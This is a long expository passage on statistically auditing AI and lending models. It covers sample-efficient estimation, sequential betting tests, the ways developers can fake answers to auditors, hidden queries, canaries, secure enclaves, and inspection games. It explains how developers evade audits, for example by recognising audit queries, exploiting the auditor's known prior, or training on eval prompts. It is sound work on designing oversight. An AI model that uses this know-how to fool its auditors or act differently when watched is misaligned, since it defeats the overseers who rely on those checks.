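The predictions can come from any source. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the difference estimator to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from machine-learning systems. They tested the method on six scientific problems by counting how many real measurements it took to establish a finding at 95% confidence. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, for example, they needed 449 galaxies classified by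 people, or 189 if they also used a computer's predictions. Across the six problems, the predictions reduced the number of real measurements needed by 15% to 60%. Treating the predictions as real measurements gave an interval that missed the true value every time.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method achieves its guaranteed error rates, while an earlier way of correcting predictions does so only under unrealistic conditions, such as a perfect prediction model.

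She and Lin tested a shortcut without a correction in a setting closer to auditing. They skipped questions that recent versions of their data-analysis agent had almost always passed or almost always failed, and filled in the expected results. Running 69% of the benchmark this way gave an average error of 1.54 percentage points, compared with 0.93 points for running a random 67%.

The auditor can also limit the harm from bad predictions. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the predictions by a factor chosen from the data. For coin-toss predictions the best factor is 0, which reduces the method to ordinary sampling. The paper reports that this version is essentially never worse than ignoring the predictions, but the guarantee is for large samples, and small ones can fall slightly short. In one simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026),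 fitted predictions made the intervals about half as long as those from real data alone, but the intervals contained the true value 94% of the time instead of 95%.

An auditor of a chatbot could use the same method to reduce the number of answers experts must judge. An AI grader would mark every answer, and experts would check a random sample of its marks. But when failures are rare, the grader has to be extremely accurate. If one answer in 100 is dangerous and the grader is wrong about one answer in 100, Var(Y − f) is about 0.01, the same as Var(Y), and experts would have to check as many answers as they would without the grader.

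### Draw informative questions more often

The random sample can give some questions a higher chance of being picked than others, as long as the auditor knows those chances and weights the results to correct for them, as in importance sampling. For example, an error on a question with three times the average chance of being picked counts a third as much.

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use this to estimate benchmark scores. They predict a new model's answers from those of earlier models, using a method closely related to item response theory, and update the predictions after each answer. If a question's predicted chance of a correct answer is p, the ideal chance of selecting it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A question with p = 50% should therefore come up about five times as often as one with p = 99%. Early in the test,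 the method also favours questions that reveal most about the new model's abilities. It always gives every question some chance of selection, because prediction errors on excluded questions would go uncorrected.

The researchers sorted about 4,400 models by release date, used the older half as history, and tested the method on the newer half. On MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions, the method's 1,500 queries gave as narrow an interval as 7,515 random ones. With complete histories, matching the method generally took four to five times as many random queries, or 1.8 to 2.4 times as many queries with the best established method. These figures leave out the queries the researchers used to tune the method on earlier models.

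The intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, with no systematic decline for newer or more accurate models. Uncorrected regression, by contrast, did badly on stronger models. With the correction, a misleading history leaves the auditor with a less precise estimate instead of a wrong one that looks precise.

The number of queries saved depends on how many earlier results the auditor has. When the researchers had none for a benchmark and had to carry over what they knew from another, the method did at most as well as random sampling with 1.32 times as many queries. Wu and colleagues say that without useful information, the method can't be expected to beat random sampling.

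Its 95% confidence level is also approximate. Wu and colleagues calculate that one standard bound, which doesn't rely on large samples, would give a margin of about ±157 percentage points after 1,200 queries. That is useless for a score between 0 and 100. The lender's check is much simpler, and its 95% guarantee doesn't rely on an approximation.

### Stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough

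The auditor who found the hidden band had planned to sample 148 people per group and then wanted 427. Extending a sample because of its results can invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Even if the lender treats both groups equally, an auditor who repeats the test after every few answers will eventually get an unlucky run that looks like discrimination.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In each round, the auditor picks a random member of each group and bets a share b of the stake that the lender will approve the one from group 1 and refuse the one from group 0. The round multiplies the stake by

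1 + b(Y₁ − Y₀),

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the two decisions. If both decisions are the same, the stake doesn't change.

If the groups have equal approval rates, no way of choosing b gives an expected profit. The chance that the stake reaches 1/η is then at most η, however long the auditor continues. At η = 0.05, the auditor can therefore check the results after every round, and stop and report unequal treatment as soon as the stake reaches 20.

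The lender with the hidden band approves 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. If an auditor bets 40% of the stake each round, the stake will reach 20 after about 73 rounds, or 146 queries. In practice the auditor doesn't know the best share to bet, or even which group the lender favours. The published method adjusts the bet after each round, which takes longer.

Laws usually allow some gap, and the auditor can test for a gap above the limit by subtracting the limit from each difference. The auditor plays one game for each direction and reports a violation if either stake reaches 40, a threshold that accounts for the two chances of a false alarm. With a limit of 10 points, catching the same lender takes about 350 rounds even with the best bet. The expected number of rounds is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance between the true gap and the limit, so marginal violations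 take much longer to catch than flagrant ones.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. In the few cases where uncorrected repeated tests detected unfair models faster than betting, they also wrongly flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time. After a standard correction made the ordinary tests stricter, they took longer than betting to detect unfair models. The betting method also works when people have unequal chances of being selected, if the auditor knows those chances, and it can continue while the model or the population changes.

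A low stake doesn't show that the lender is fair, since the auditor may have too few answers. To pass the lender early, the auditor also needs to bet against the claim that the gap exceeds the limit.

### Follow up suspicious answers

Betting lets the auditor decide when to stop, but the auditor may also want to decide which cases to test next. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of requests overall but on 30% of questions about medicine doses, which make up 5% of requests. An auditor with 50 tests notices an early failure and uses 40 of the tests on dose questions. About 12 of the 50 answers will be failures, a rate of 24%. The auditor has found a real problem, but the figure is 12 times the overall failure rate. Weighting could correct the figure if the auditor had chosen cases with known probabilities, but choices made on a hunch don't have known probabilities.

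*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a different claim, which is that the system meets a minimum standard, such as 83% accuracy, in every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of use. The auditor may pick any such group at any time, for any reason, but must draw cases from it at random. If the claim is true, no sequence of choices gives an expected profit, so a stake of 20 is again strong evidence that the claim is false.

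For example, the auditor might bet that accuracy in a suspicious group is 63% instead of 83%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If the true accuracy is 58%, the stake will reach 20 after about 18 cases. In the researchers' simulations, an auditor who already knew where the system failed could finish in 15 to 25 cases.

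Another audit covered a system that extracts information about patients' lives from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

A pass is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably pass a system before the auditor has used all the cases set aside for the search. A pass then means only that the auditor, using this particular strategy, stopped finding groups below the standard. In their simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing group. An auditor who wants to estimate how common failures are, as well as find them, should therefore set aside a separate random sample.

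### Problems a random check can't detect

The random check protects against misfit, but it assumes that the lender answers honestly. If the lender with the hidden band recognises the audit and answers every question as if it used only the cutoff, the auditor will find no disagreements and report a gap of five points with 95% confidence. To do this, the lender would have to give about 52 false answers in the 296 random checks, compared with more than 1,200 in the audit with 3,506 people per group. Asking fewer questions also gives the auditor fewer chances to catch a false answer by comparing it with another source.

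The sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws the sample, can also leave people out, such as everyone who applies through a phone app. The lender could refuse all of them without causing any disagreements.

The lender can also add the refusal band after the audit, and neither the 306-query audit nor the 7,012-query audit gives much protection against that. With 100,000 people in each group, the range of possible later gaps is 1.997 wide after the smaller audit and 1.93 wide after the larger one. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* proves that no method beats random sampling against a fully flexible model. That theorem is about how far the gap could move later, so it doesn't rule out using 306 queries instead of 7,012 to measure the current gap.

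The model-assisted audit is still subject to the 1/ε² growth that Yan and Zhang proved for very flexible families. It needs only 306 queries when the lender's decisions match the rule. If the decisions follow no such pattern, the auditor will see many disagreements and need a much larger sample.

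## Decide what to keep secret from the developer

The 306-query audit catches a lender that breaks the cutoff rule, unless the lender recognises the audit and answers as if it followed the rule. To fake its answers this way, the lender needs to know either what the auditor expects to see or which answers the auditor will read. The auditor can try to hide either, but its expectations are much harder to hide than a random choice of questions.

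### When the developer knows what looks plausible

The smaller lender has four grades of applicant. Suppose the limit on the gap is 25 points, and approving grades 3 and 4 gives the lender a gap of 30. The auditor expects a cutoff at grade 2, 3 or 4, since no real lender approves everyone or refuses everyone. If the lender knows this, it can answer as if its cutoff were grade 4. The gap then appears to be 20 points, and nothing in the answers looks odd.

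This is an example of the theorem by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues about developers who know the auditor's prior. The theorem has two premises:

- The developer's real model is in the prior, so an honest developer never looks like a liar.
- At least one model in the prior complies with the rule.

The proof takes one step: the developer picks a model from the prior that complies and gives that model's answers.

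The proof uses only the premise about compliance. The premise about honesty rules out an obvious fix, in which the auditor strikes grades 2 and 4 from its list of plausible cutoffs so that the lender has no compliant rule to imitate. The auditor would then accuse every honest lender who uses one of those cutoffs.

The theorem applies to Yan and Zhang's audits, where the prior is the model family and the developer knows it. It doesn't contradict their manipulation-proof guarantee, which covers changes the developer makes to the model after answering the auditor truthfully.

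The theorem also assumes that the auditor can check the answers only against the prior. A grade 3 customer's loan agreement would contradict a lender's claim that it starts lending at grade 4.

### A private set of labelled cases

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest building the prior from a private dataset of cases with known correct answers, such as photos that people have labelled as smiling or not smiling. The auditor sends the cases to the developer and measures how far the developer's answers are from the labels. If the distance exceeds a threshold, τ, the auditor suspects that the developer has altered its answers.

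Suppose the auditor sends 400 cases, 200 from each group, and becomes suspicious if more than 80 answers disagree with the labels. The developer's real model disagrees on 60. Each false answer adds at most one disagreement, so the developer can falsify 20 answers without crossing the threshold. Those 20 answers lower the gap between the groups by 10 percentage points. The auditor could lower the threshold to 60, but would then accuse honest developers whose models are slightly less accurate.

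To calculate the chance of catching a developer, the paper treats a set of m answers as a point in m-dimensional space. The plausible sets of answers fill a ball of radius τ around the labels. The sets with no gap form a flat surface, and the distance δ from the labels to that surface measures how unfair the labels themselves are. The developer closes the gap with the smallest possible change by moving to the nearest point on the surface. The auditor catches the developer if that point is outside the ball.

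If the labels have no gap, δ is 0 and the surface passes through the centre of the ball. Moving straight to it never takes the developer further from the labels, so the auditor never catches anyone. If δ = τ, the surface only touches the ball, and the auditor catches practically every attempt. For values in between, write r = δ/τ. The chance of detection is

(∫₀ʳ g(u) du − r·g(r)) / ∫₀¹ g(u) du, where g(u) = (1 − u²)^((m−1)/2).

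This corrects a sign error in the published formula, which can give probabilities above 1. With r = 0.1, the auditor catches about 20% of attempts with 100 queries and 74% with 400. Doubling r has about the same effect as quadrupling the number of queries.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the developer's true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. In 400 dimensions, 98% of a ball's volume lies within 1% of its surface, so the typical developer in this calculation already looks almost suspicious, and a small change to its answers is enough to expose it. A real developer with an accurate model can change its answers more before they look suspicious.

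A high r would also make an honest developer look suspicious. As δ approaches τ, hardly any fair set of answers counts as plausible, even if the developer has honestly closed its gap.

### How much unfairness the labels let through

The researchers tested the idea on two datasets. In census data from Minnesota, the models predicted whether people had jobs, and the two groups were white people and everyone else. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the models predicted attributes such as smiling, and the groups were men and women. To simulate a dishonest developer, they applied standard methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see.

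The developer could hide a difference of 10 to 20 points between the groups, which was the model's whole gap in almost every case. Even unmanipulated models gave answers that differed from the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so altered answers didn't stand out much.

The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. In one of four settings, predicting smiles, the amount of unfairness a developer could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew. In the other three, the developer could still hide some unfairness at every audit size. Smiles are easy to predict, so models for that task have similar accuracy and the auditor can use a tight threshold.

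Even the result for smiles depends on the labels staying secret. The developer receives the photos, and anyone who looks at them can see who is smiling. A developer who labelled the photos would know the auditor's prior, and the theorem would apply again. The developer would find it harder to guess whether a stranger has a job, but models are also less accurate at this, so the auditor has to use a looser threshold.

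### Hide which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues instead hide the auditor's questions by drawing them from a shared list of candidate inputs. The developer first answers the whole list and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers without the developer learning which ones.

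The last step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends one encrypted number for each candidate, a 1 for the candidate whose answer it wants and a 0 for every other. The developer multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results without decrypting anything. The total is the encrypted answer the auditor wanted, and only the auditor has the key. The auditor can also check that the reply comes from the answers the developer fixed at the start.

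Each query took only about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data for a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers. Running the model itself on encrypted inputs would remove the need for a shared list, but it would be much slower.

The auditor could also ask to see every answer on the list, which would give a more accurate estimate but require the developer to reveal far more about its model. Hiding the selection also helps after the audit, because a developer who doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor recorded can't safely keep those and change the rest.

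### How many false answers it takes

To detect false answers, the auditor includes canary queries, inputs whose true answers it already knows. Let f be the share of answers the developer falsifies, k the number of canaries, and q the chance that the developer fails to recognise a canary. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − qf)^k.

Godinot and colleagues give an example with 400 queries, 2,000 candidates, two equal groups, five canaries and q = 0.8. Suppose the limit on the gap is 25 points and the lender's true gap is 26. If the lender can see the 400 questions, it needs two false answers to pass, and the canaries catch it about 2% of the time. If the questions are hidden, the paper's formula gives 220 false answers among the 2,000, and the canaries catch the lender about 37% of the time.

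Two, however, is the minimum number of false answers that can work. Using 220 guarantees the lender at least a 95% chance of passing, though far fewer can be enough. An appendix to the paper reduces the 220 to 198 by taking into account that the auditor reads a fifth of the list. Both 220 and 198 come from cautious inequalities, whereas the table uses the normal approximation, with approval rates near 50%.

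| Audit | False answers | Share of answers | Chance of passing | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible questions | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 100% | 2% |
| Hidden questions | None | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Hidden questions | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 2% |
| Hidden questions | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 95% | 16% |
| Hidden questions | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | Over 99.9% | 37% |

A lender that accepts a 50% chance of passing needs only ten false answers, the same share as two in 400, and runs the same 2% risk. But a truthful lender would pass 41% of the time anyway, because 400 answers are too few to reliably distinguish a gap of 26 points from one of 25. For a 95% chance of passing, the lender has to run about eight times the risk it would run if it could see the questions. Keeping the questions secret is therefore a real improvement, though less than half the size of the one in the paper's example.

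The uncertainty that deters a dishonest lender also harms honest ones. A lender with a true gap of 24 points, which is within the example's limit of 25, would fail this audit about 41% of the time. That limit is also very generous. With a limit of 5 points, a lender with no gap would fail about one time in four. An auditor who wants to enforce a strict limit therefore needs a much larger sample, whether or not the questions are hidden.

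### Small groups and the choice of canaries

Godinot and colleagues also calculated the effect for models trained on three real datasets of credit-card customers, criminal defendants and Twitter posts. They grouped people in seven ways, including by gender, race and language. In each case, the auditor read half of the candidate answers and the developer tried to hide half of its gap. With 50 canaries, keeping the questions secret from the developer raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for defendants grouped by race, and from 20% to 36% for credit-card customers grouped by gender.

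The chance of detection nearly doubled in five of the seven cases and rose by less in the two where it was already high, but these gains depend on the assumption that the developer would remove its whole gap. That is twice what it had to remove when it could see the questions. The researchers assumed this because, for an 80% chance of passing, the paper's formula requires a gap below zero in all seven cases, which is impossible. For defendants grouped by race, removing the whole gap takes 156 false answers. By the normal approximation, about 94 would be enough for an 80% chance of passing, and the canaries would detect them about 75% of the time instead of 90%.

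The weakest result was for Twitter posts grouped by language, where hiding the questions raised detection only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The gap there was just 0.8 points, and the smaller group made up about 8% of the posts. Both facts help the developer, since the share of all answers it must falsify is

(reduction in the gap) × (smaller group's share of the list).

If the smaller group were this small, 50 canaries would catch the developer only about 42% of the time, even with a 16-point gap like the one for the defendants.

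The auditor can make up some of the difference by drawing half the canaries from each group. Suppose the developer falsifies a share x of one group's answers and y of the other's, each in the direction that narrows the gap. The gap falls by x + y, and a canary equally likely to come from either group has a (x + y)/2 chance of being among the falsified answers. That chance no longer depends on group size or on how the developer divides its false answers between the groups. For the Twitter posts, detection would rise from 2.8% to about 16%.

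The auditor can also choose canaries whose true answers a dishonest developer would want to change. For the lender, these are people it approved in the favoured group and people it refused in the other. If the approval rates are 63% and 37%, using only such canaries raises the chance of catching a developer who gives 84 false answers from 16% to about 24%, with five canaries in both cases. Any use of canaries requires enough people whose real decisions the auditor knows without the developer suspecting it.

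### Where the known answers come from

Auditors can get known answers from customers' records, or by using the developer's public service as an ordinary customer. Some of these answers may be wrong, because a customer has the wrong date or the auditor matches a record to the wrong person. If 5.8% of them are wrong, an auditor who uses just five canaries and treats any mismatch as proof of manipulation will accuse an honest developer about 26% of the time.

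Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show how to allow for such errors. The auditor compares the developer's answers with an independent source and counts the mismatches. If the auditor's matching is right with probability a, an honest developer produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − a. A developer who falsifies a share f of its answers produces them at a rate of

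fa + (1 − f)(1 − a).

The researchers tested the method on census income data, using people's first names to guess their gender with 94.2% accuracy. With a = 94.2% and f = 10%, the mismatch rate rises from 5.8% to 14.6%, so in 127 comparisons the auditor would expect about 7 mismatches from the honest developer and 19 from the dishonest one. The researchers detected manipulation 70% of the time when 127 of their 750 queries were comparisons.

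The auditor has to measure the rate at which records normally fail to match, and has to do so without the developer's help. A developer who persuades the auditor that this rate is 15% can falsify 10% of its answers without raising suspicion. The paper proves that a developer who can influence this rate can always hide a manipulation that satisfies the fairness rule.

During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers made such a comparison and found large discrepancies between the data TikTok gave researchers through its official service and what its public interface displayed.

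### Questions the developer never sees

Sharing the candidate list with the developer weakens the audit, because it reveals every input the auditor might test. The developer could treat the 2,000 people on the list fairly and everyone else as before. Chatbot evaluations have a similar problem, since a developer who sees the prompts can train the chatbot on them.

A contract is the simplest protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's inputs without consent. It also suggests adding "canary data" to test sets, which helps an auditor find out later whether a model was trained on them. Canary data is different from the canary queries described above.

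Secure hardware lets the auditor rely less on such promises. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbot safety, inside a secure enclave. An enclave keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The evaluators never saw the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google never saw the prompts, even though the enclave ran in Google's own cloud.

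*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. The institute had reason to hide its biology test questions from everyone, since they could contain information about biological weapons. The enclave issued certificates proving that it ran only code both sides had approved. Once the model and questions were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours.

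With an enclave, the auditor needs no shared list, and the developer can't alter individual answers after reading the questions. But both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the developer can still guess what kinds of questions the auditor will ask and prepare the model for them.

### The Meta Ad Library

Meta guessed regulators' questions in this way. Anyone can search its Ad Library for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using the library to look for fraudulent ads, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff knew that the regulators treated the searches as a "simple test" of the company's efforts against fraud.

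Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they reported finding fewer than 100 in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

Meta later compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for. It added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it used in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

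Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading. He said Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year.

If Meta deleted the ads everywhere, the search results were accurate and Meta was not answering selectively. The audit failed because of its distributional assumption that the ads regulators found were typical of the rest. Suppose a platform has 10,000 fraudulent ads, and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes only 5% of the fraud, but the same searches then find none. A developer who trains a model on a published subset of a benchmark gets the same kind of improvement.

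The dispute over Meta's handling of scam ads continues. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a provisional finding that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk from these ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding includes nothing about searches of the Ad Library. Meta "firmly" rejected it (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

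Private information retrieval would have hidden the Japanese regulators' individual searches, but Meta could still have guessed popular terms. A random sample of all the ads that users in Japan saw would have been much harder to prepare for. Unless Meta chose the sample, it could have improved the result only by reducing fraud across the whole platform.

### Secrets that leak and secrets the auditor can renew

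A developer can learn an auditor's expectations from experience, just as it can learn the regulators' search terms. It learns something about the threshold for suspicion from every verdict. If there are 100 possible thresholds, seven verdicts could in principle be enough to identify the right one, by the same halving search that finds a lender's cutoff. Real developers would learn more slowly because they would try to avoid failing audits, but an auditor who explains its verdicts reveals much more than a pass or fail would. The auditor also can't simply invent new expectations each year, because they have to fit how honest models behave.

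A random selection of questions is different because the auditor can make a new one for every audit. If the auditor draws 400 candidates from 2,000 each time, about 80 of them will also have been in the previous audit, but the developer can't tell which 80. The auditor can publish the fairness limit, the sample size and the sampling method without weakening the audit. Cryptographers likewise design systems to remain secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key.

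The auditor should also replace the candidate list from time to time, preferably with recent applicants, since new selections from an old list don't help if the developer has prepared for everyone on it. It should replace canaries too, once it has disclosed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies have a chance to correct factual errors and present further evidence before an auditor finalises its conclusions, and a developer can't contest a canary without seeing it.

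Secrecy also gives the developer a reason to distrust the auditor, who could draw several samples and report the worst. To rule this out, the auditor can give a third party the random numbers that determine the selection before the developer commits to its answers. The third party can later confirm that the auditor used those numbers, but shouldn't share them with the developer, who would then know which answers it could safely change.

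## Divide inspections when the developer can respond

Even if a developer can't find out the individual questions, it can often work out how frequently an auditor inspects and which areas get the most attention. It can then break the rule when or where an inspection is least likely. The auditor therefore needs a policy that still works after the developer has reacted to it.

### How often to inspect

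Suppose a developer gains 1 by breaking a rule, and an inspection always reveals the violation and leads to a fine of 5. If the auditor inspects with probability p, the developer's expected profit from the violation is

1 − 5p,

which falls to zero when the auditor inspects 20% of the time. Less reliable inspections have to be more frequent. If they caught 90% of violations and wrongly led to a fine for 10% of compliant developers, breaking the rule would raise the chance of a fine after an inspection by only 80 percentage points. The auditor would then have to inspect 25% of the time.

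Suppose each inspection also costs the auditor 1 unit, and a violation does 10 units of harm unless an inspection stops it. An auditor who was sure the developer would comply would save money by never inspecting. But the developer would then break the rule, and the auditor would want to start inspecting again.

The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning both sides choose at random and neither can gain by changing its odds. The auditor inspects 20% of the time, which leaves the developer indifferent between complying and breaking the rule. The developer breaks the rule 10% of the time, which leaves the auditor indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, because an inspection then prevents 1 unit of harm on average and costs 1 unit.

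### Announce the policy first

In that equilibrium, the auditor loses an average of 1 per round. The auditor can do much better by announcing an inspection rate of 21% and sticking to it. The developer would then lose an average of 0.05 by breaking the rule, so a rational developer complies, and the auditor's only loss is an average of 0.21 from the inspections. The developer is no worse off, because its expected profit was already zero.

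Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Columbia University's *Lecture note 16 Stackelberg games* proves that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, meaning any outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. This is because the leader can always announce the strategy it would have used in equilibrium. The proof assumes that a follower with two equally good options picks the one the leader prefers. Raising the inspection rate slightly, from 20% to 21%, avoids relying on that assumption.

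*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) argues that this kind of leadership suits inspections. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) finds that, in a series of inspections, the inspector should use the same random schedule with or without commitment. When the inspector commits first, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain. Without that commitment, it sometimes breaks the rules. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for inspections that can raise false alarms.

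The auditor has to announce only the rate, so the dates and the questions can stay secret.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to companies that must remove people's data from trained models on request. Thorough removal makes a model less accurate, so a company may be tempted to do it badly. The auditor chooses how many tests to run and fines the company if any test fails. Lin and colleagues prove that disclosing the number of tests is more cost-effective for the auditor than hiding it, and in their experiments both sides gained from disclosure. They report that disclosed auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an existing method, though a percentage that large probably reflects a very low starting payoff.

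### Why higher fines may not reduce violations

Suppose the legislature doubles the fine from 5 to 10 and the auditor can't commit to a policy. In the new equilibrium, the auditor inspects 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the developer still breaks the rule 10% of the time.

This penalty paradox arises because each side's odds have to keep the other side indifferent. The fine affects the developer's payoff, so it determines how often the auditor inspects. How often the developer breaks the rule depends on the auditor's payoffs. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive both rates for a model in which the auditor also pays for false accusations. Write c for the cost of an inspection, v for the value of catching a violation, and w for the cost of inspecting a compliant developer, on top of c. Then

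inspection rate = gain / fine,

violation rate = (c + w) / (v + w).

With c = 1, v = 10 and w = 0, the violation rate is 10%, as before. If w rises to 2, perhaps because developers sue over needless inspections, the violation rate rises to 25%. With w = 0, halving the inspection cost c halves the violation rate to 5%.

The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to an inspection rate. When the fine doubles, the auditor can announce a rate of 11%, and the developer still complies. The higher fine then reduces inspections without increasing violations.

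### Choose between two areas

An auditor with a fixed number of queries also has to decide where to use them. Suppose a chatbot may break a rule in one of two areas, A or B. The auditor has 100 queries, and each one used in the area with the violation has an independent 5% chance of catching it. In past audits, 90% of violations were in area A.

If the auditor sends n queries to the area with the violation, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares three ways to divide the queries.

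| Queries in A and B | Caught if the past pattern holds | Caught if the violation is in A | Caught if the developer moves it to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 93% | 99% | 40% |
| 71 and 29 | 95% | 97% | 77% |
| 50 and 50 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The 90/10 split is the model-based allocation, and the 50/50 split is the minimax one because it leaves the developer no weaker area to pick. Compared with the even split, the 90/10 split raises the chance of detection by less than one percentage point if the forecast is right and lowers it by 52 points if the developer moves to B. An auditor who thinks the chance of such a move is above about 1.5% should prefer the even split.

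This comparison slightly understates the forecast's value, because matching queries to past violations is a poor way to use it. By the 90th query in area A, the auditor has almost certainly caught any violation there, while an 11th query in area B would still add three percentage points to the chance of a catch in B. If the past pattern holds, the best split is 71/29. It beats the even split unless the chance of a move is above about 17%, and it beats 90/10 in both cases. An auditor who splits evenly would need about 120 queries to match the 95% that the 71/29 split achieves with 100.

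### When a forecast saves more

A forecast helps more when the auditor has very few queries. With ten, sending them all to area A catches 36% of violations if the past pattern holds, compared with 23% for an even split.

Concentrating queries where past violations occurred also helps more when there are many areas. Suppose there are 20, with 90% of past violations in area A and the rest spread evenly over the other 19. If the pattern holds, the best use of 100 queries is to send them all to A, which catches 89% of violations. Sending five to each area catches 23%, and an even split would need about 880 queries to reach 89%. But a developer who knows that all the queries go to A can break the rule anywhere else without any risk of detection.

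The auditor can safely use such a forecast when the developer can't react to it. For instance, the developer may not know about the fault, or may have finalized the model before having any way to learn how the auditor would divide the queries.

### Deterrence can take fewer queries than detection

An auditor can deter violations even if it misses many of them. If a violation gains the developer 1 and the fine is 5, a 20% chance of detection removes the expected profit. Five queries in an area give a 23% chance, so ten queries, five in each area, are enough to deter a rational developer from breaking the rule in either, and the 90/10 split would deter it too.

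The split matters more when fines are low. To deter a violation in the less protected area, the fine must be at least 2.5 times the gain under the 90/10 split, 1.3 times under 71/29 and 1.1 times under 50/50. In the example with 20 areas, five queries in each would deter a developer facing a fine of 5, although they would miss 77% of any violations that still occurred. Spreading queries thinly and evenly therefore works well against a developer who weighs the fine against the gain, but following the forecast is better for finding accidental failures.

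The minimax choice is sometimes an uneven spread, because some violations are more profitable than others. If the developer gained 2 from a violation in area B and 1 from a violation in area A, the auditor would need a 40% chance of detection in B and 20% in A, which takes ten queries in B and five in A.

### Audit games

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) works out this kind of allocation for organisations that check their own staff, such as a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital can inspect one of several targets, such as past accesses to records. It announces the chance of inspecting each target and the punishment, and the employee then picks the most attractive target to violate. In the best policy, every target the hospital might inspect is equally attractive to the employee, and the hospital doesn't inspect targets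 that would be less attractive even without inspections. This holds unless the best policy sets no punishment or always inspects the same target.

Severe punishments also harm the hospital, because fear of them worsens the working environment even if nobody breaks a rule. To add this trade-off to the developer's example, suppose each unit of the fine costs the auditor 0.01, and the auditor inspects just often enough to remove the profit. A fine of 5 costs 0.05 and requires inspections that cost 0.20, for a total of 0.25. A fine of 10 reduces the total to 0.20, but a fine of 20 raises it back to 0.25.

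With many targets, the results may get worse and then improve again as the punishment increases, so the hospital can't find the best punishment by raising it until the results stop improving. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that finds, in a manageable time, a policy as close to the best one as the hospital wants.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models several inspectors who can each check only certain targets. This fits AI audits, where an expert in biological weapons can't necessarily judge a lending model. If only one inspector is qualified to check two areas, the chances of inspecting those areas can't add up to more than 100%, however many other inspectors are free. The researchers used such limits directly to compute policies up to three times as fast for audit games, and over 100 times as fast for similar games that don't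 involve choosing a punishment. The experiments measured computing time, so they don't show whether the policies would deter anyone.

### Audits of many claims

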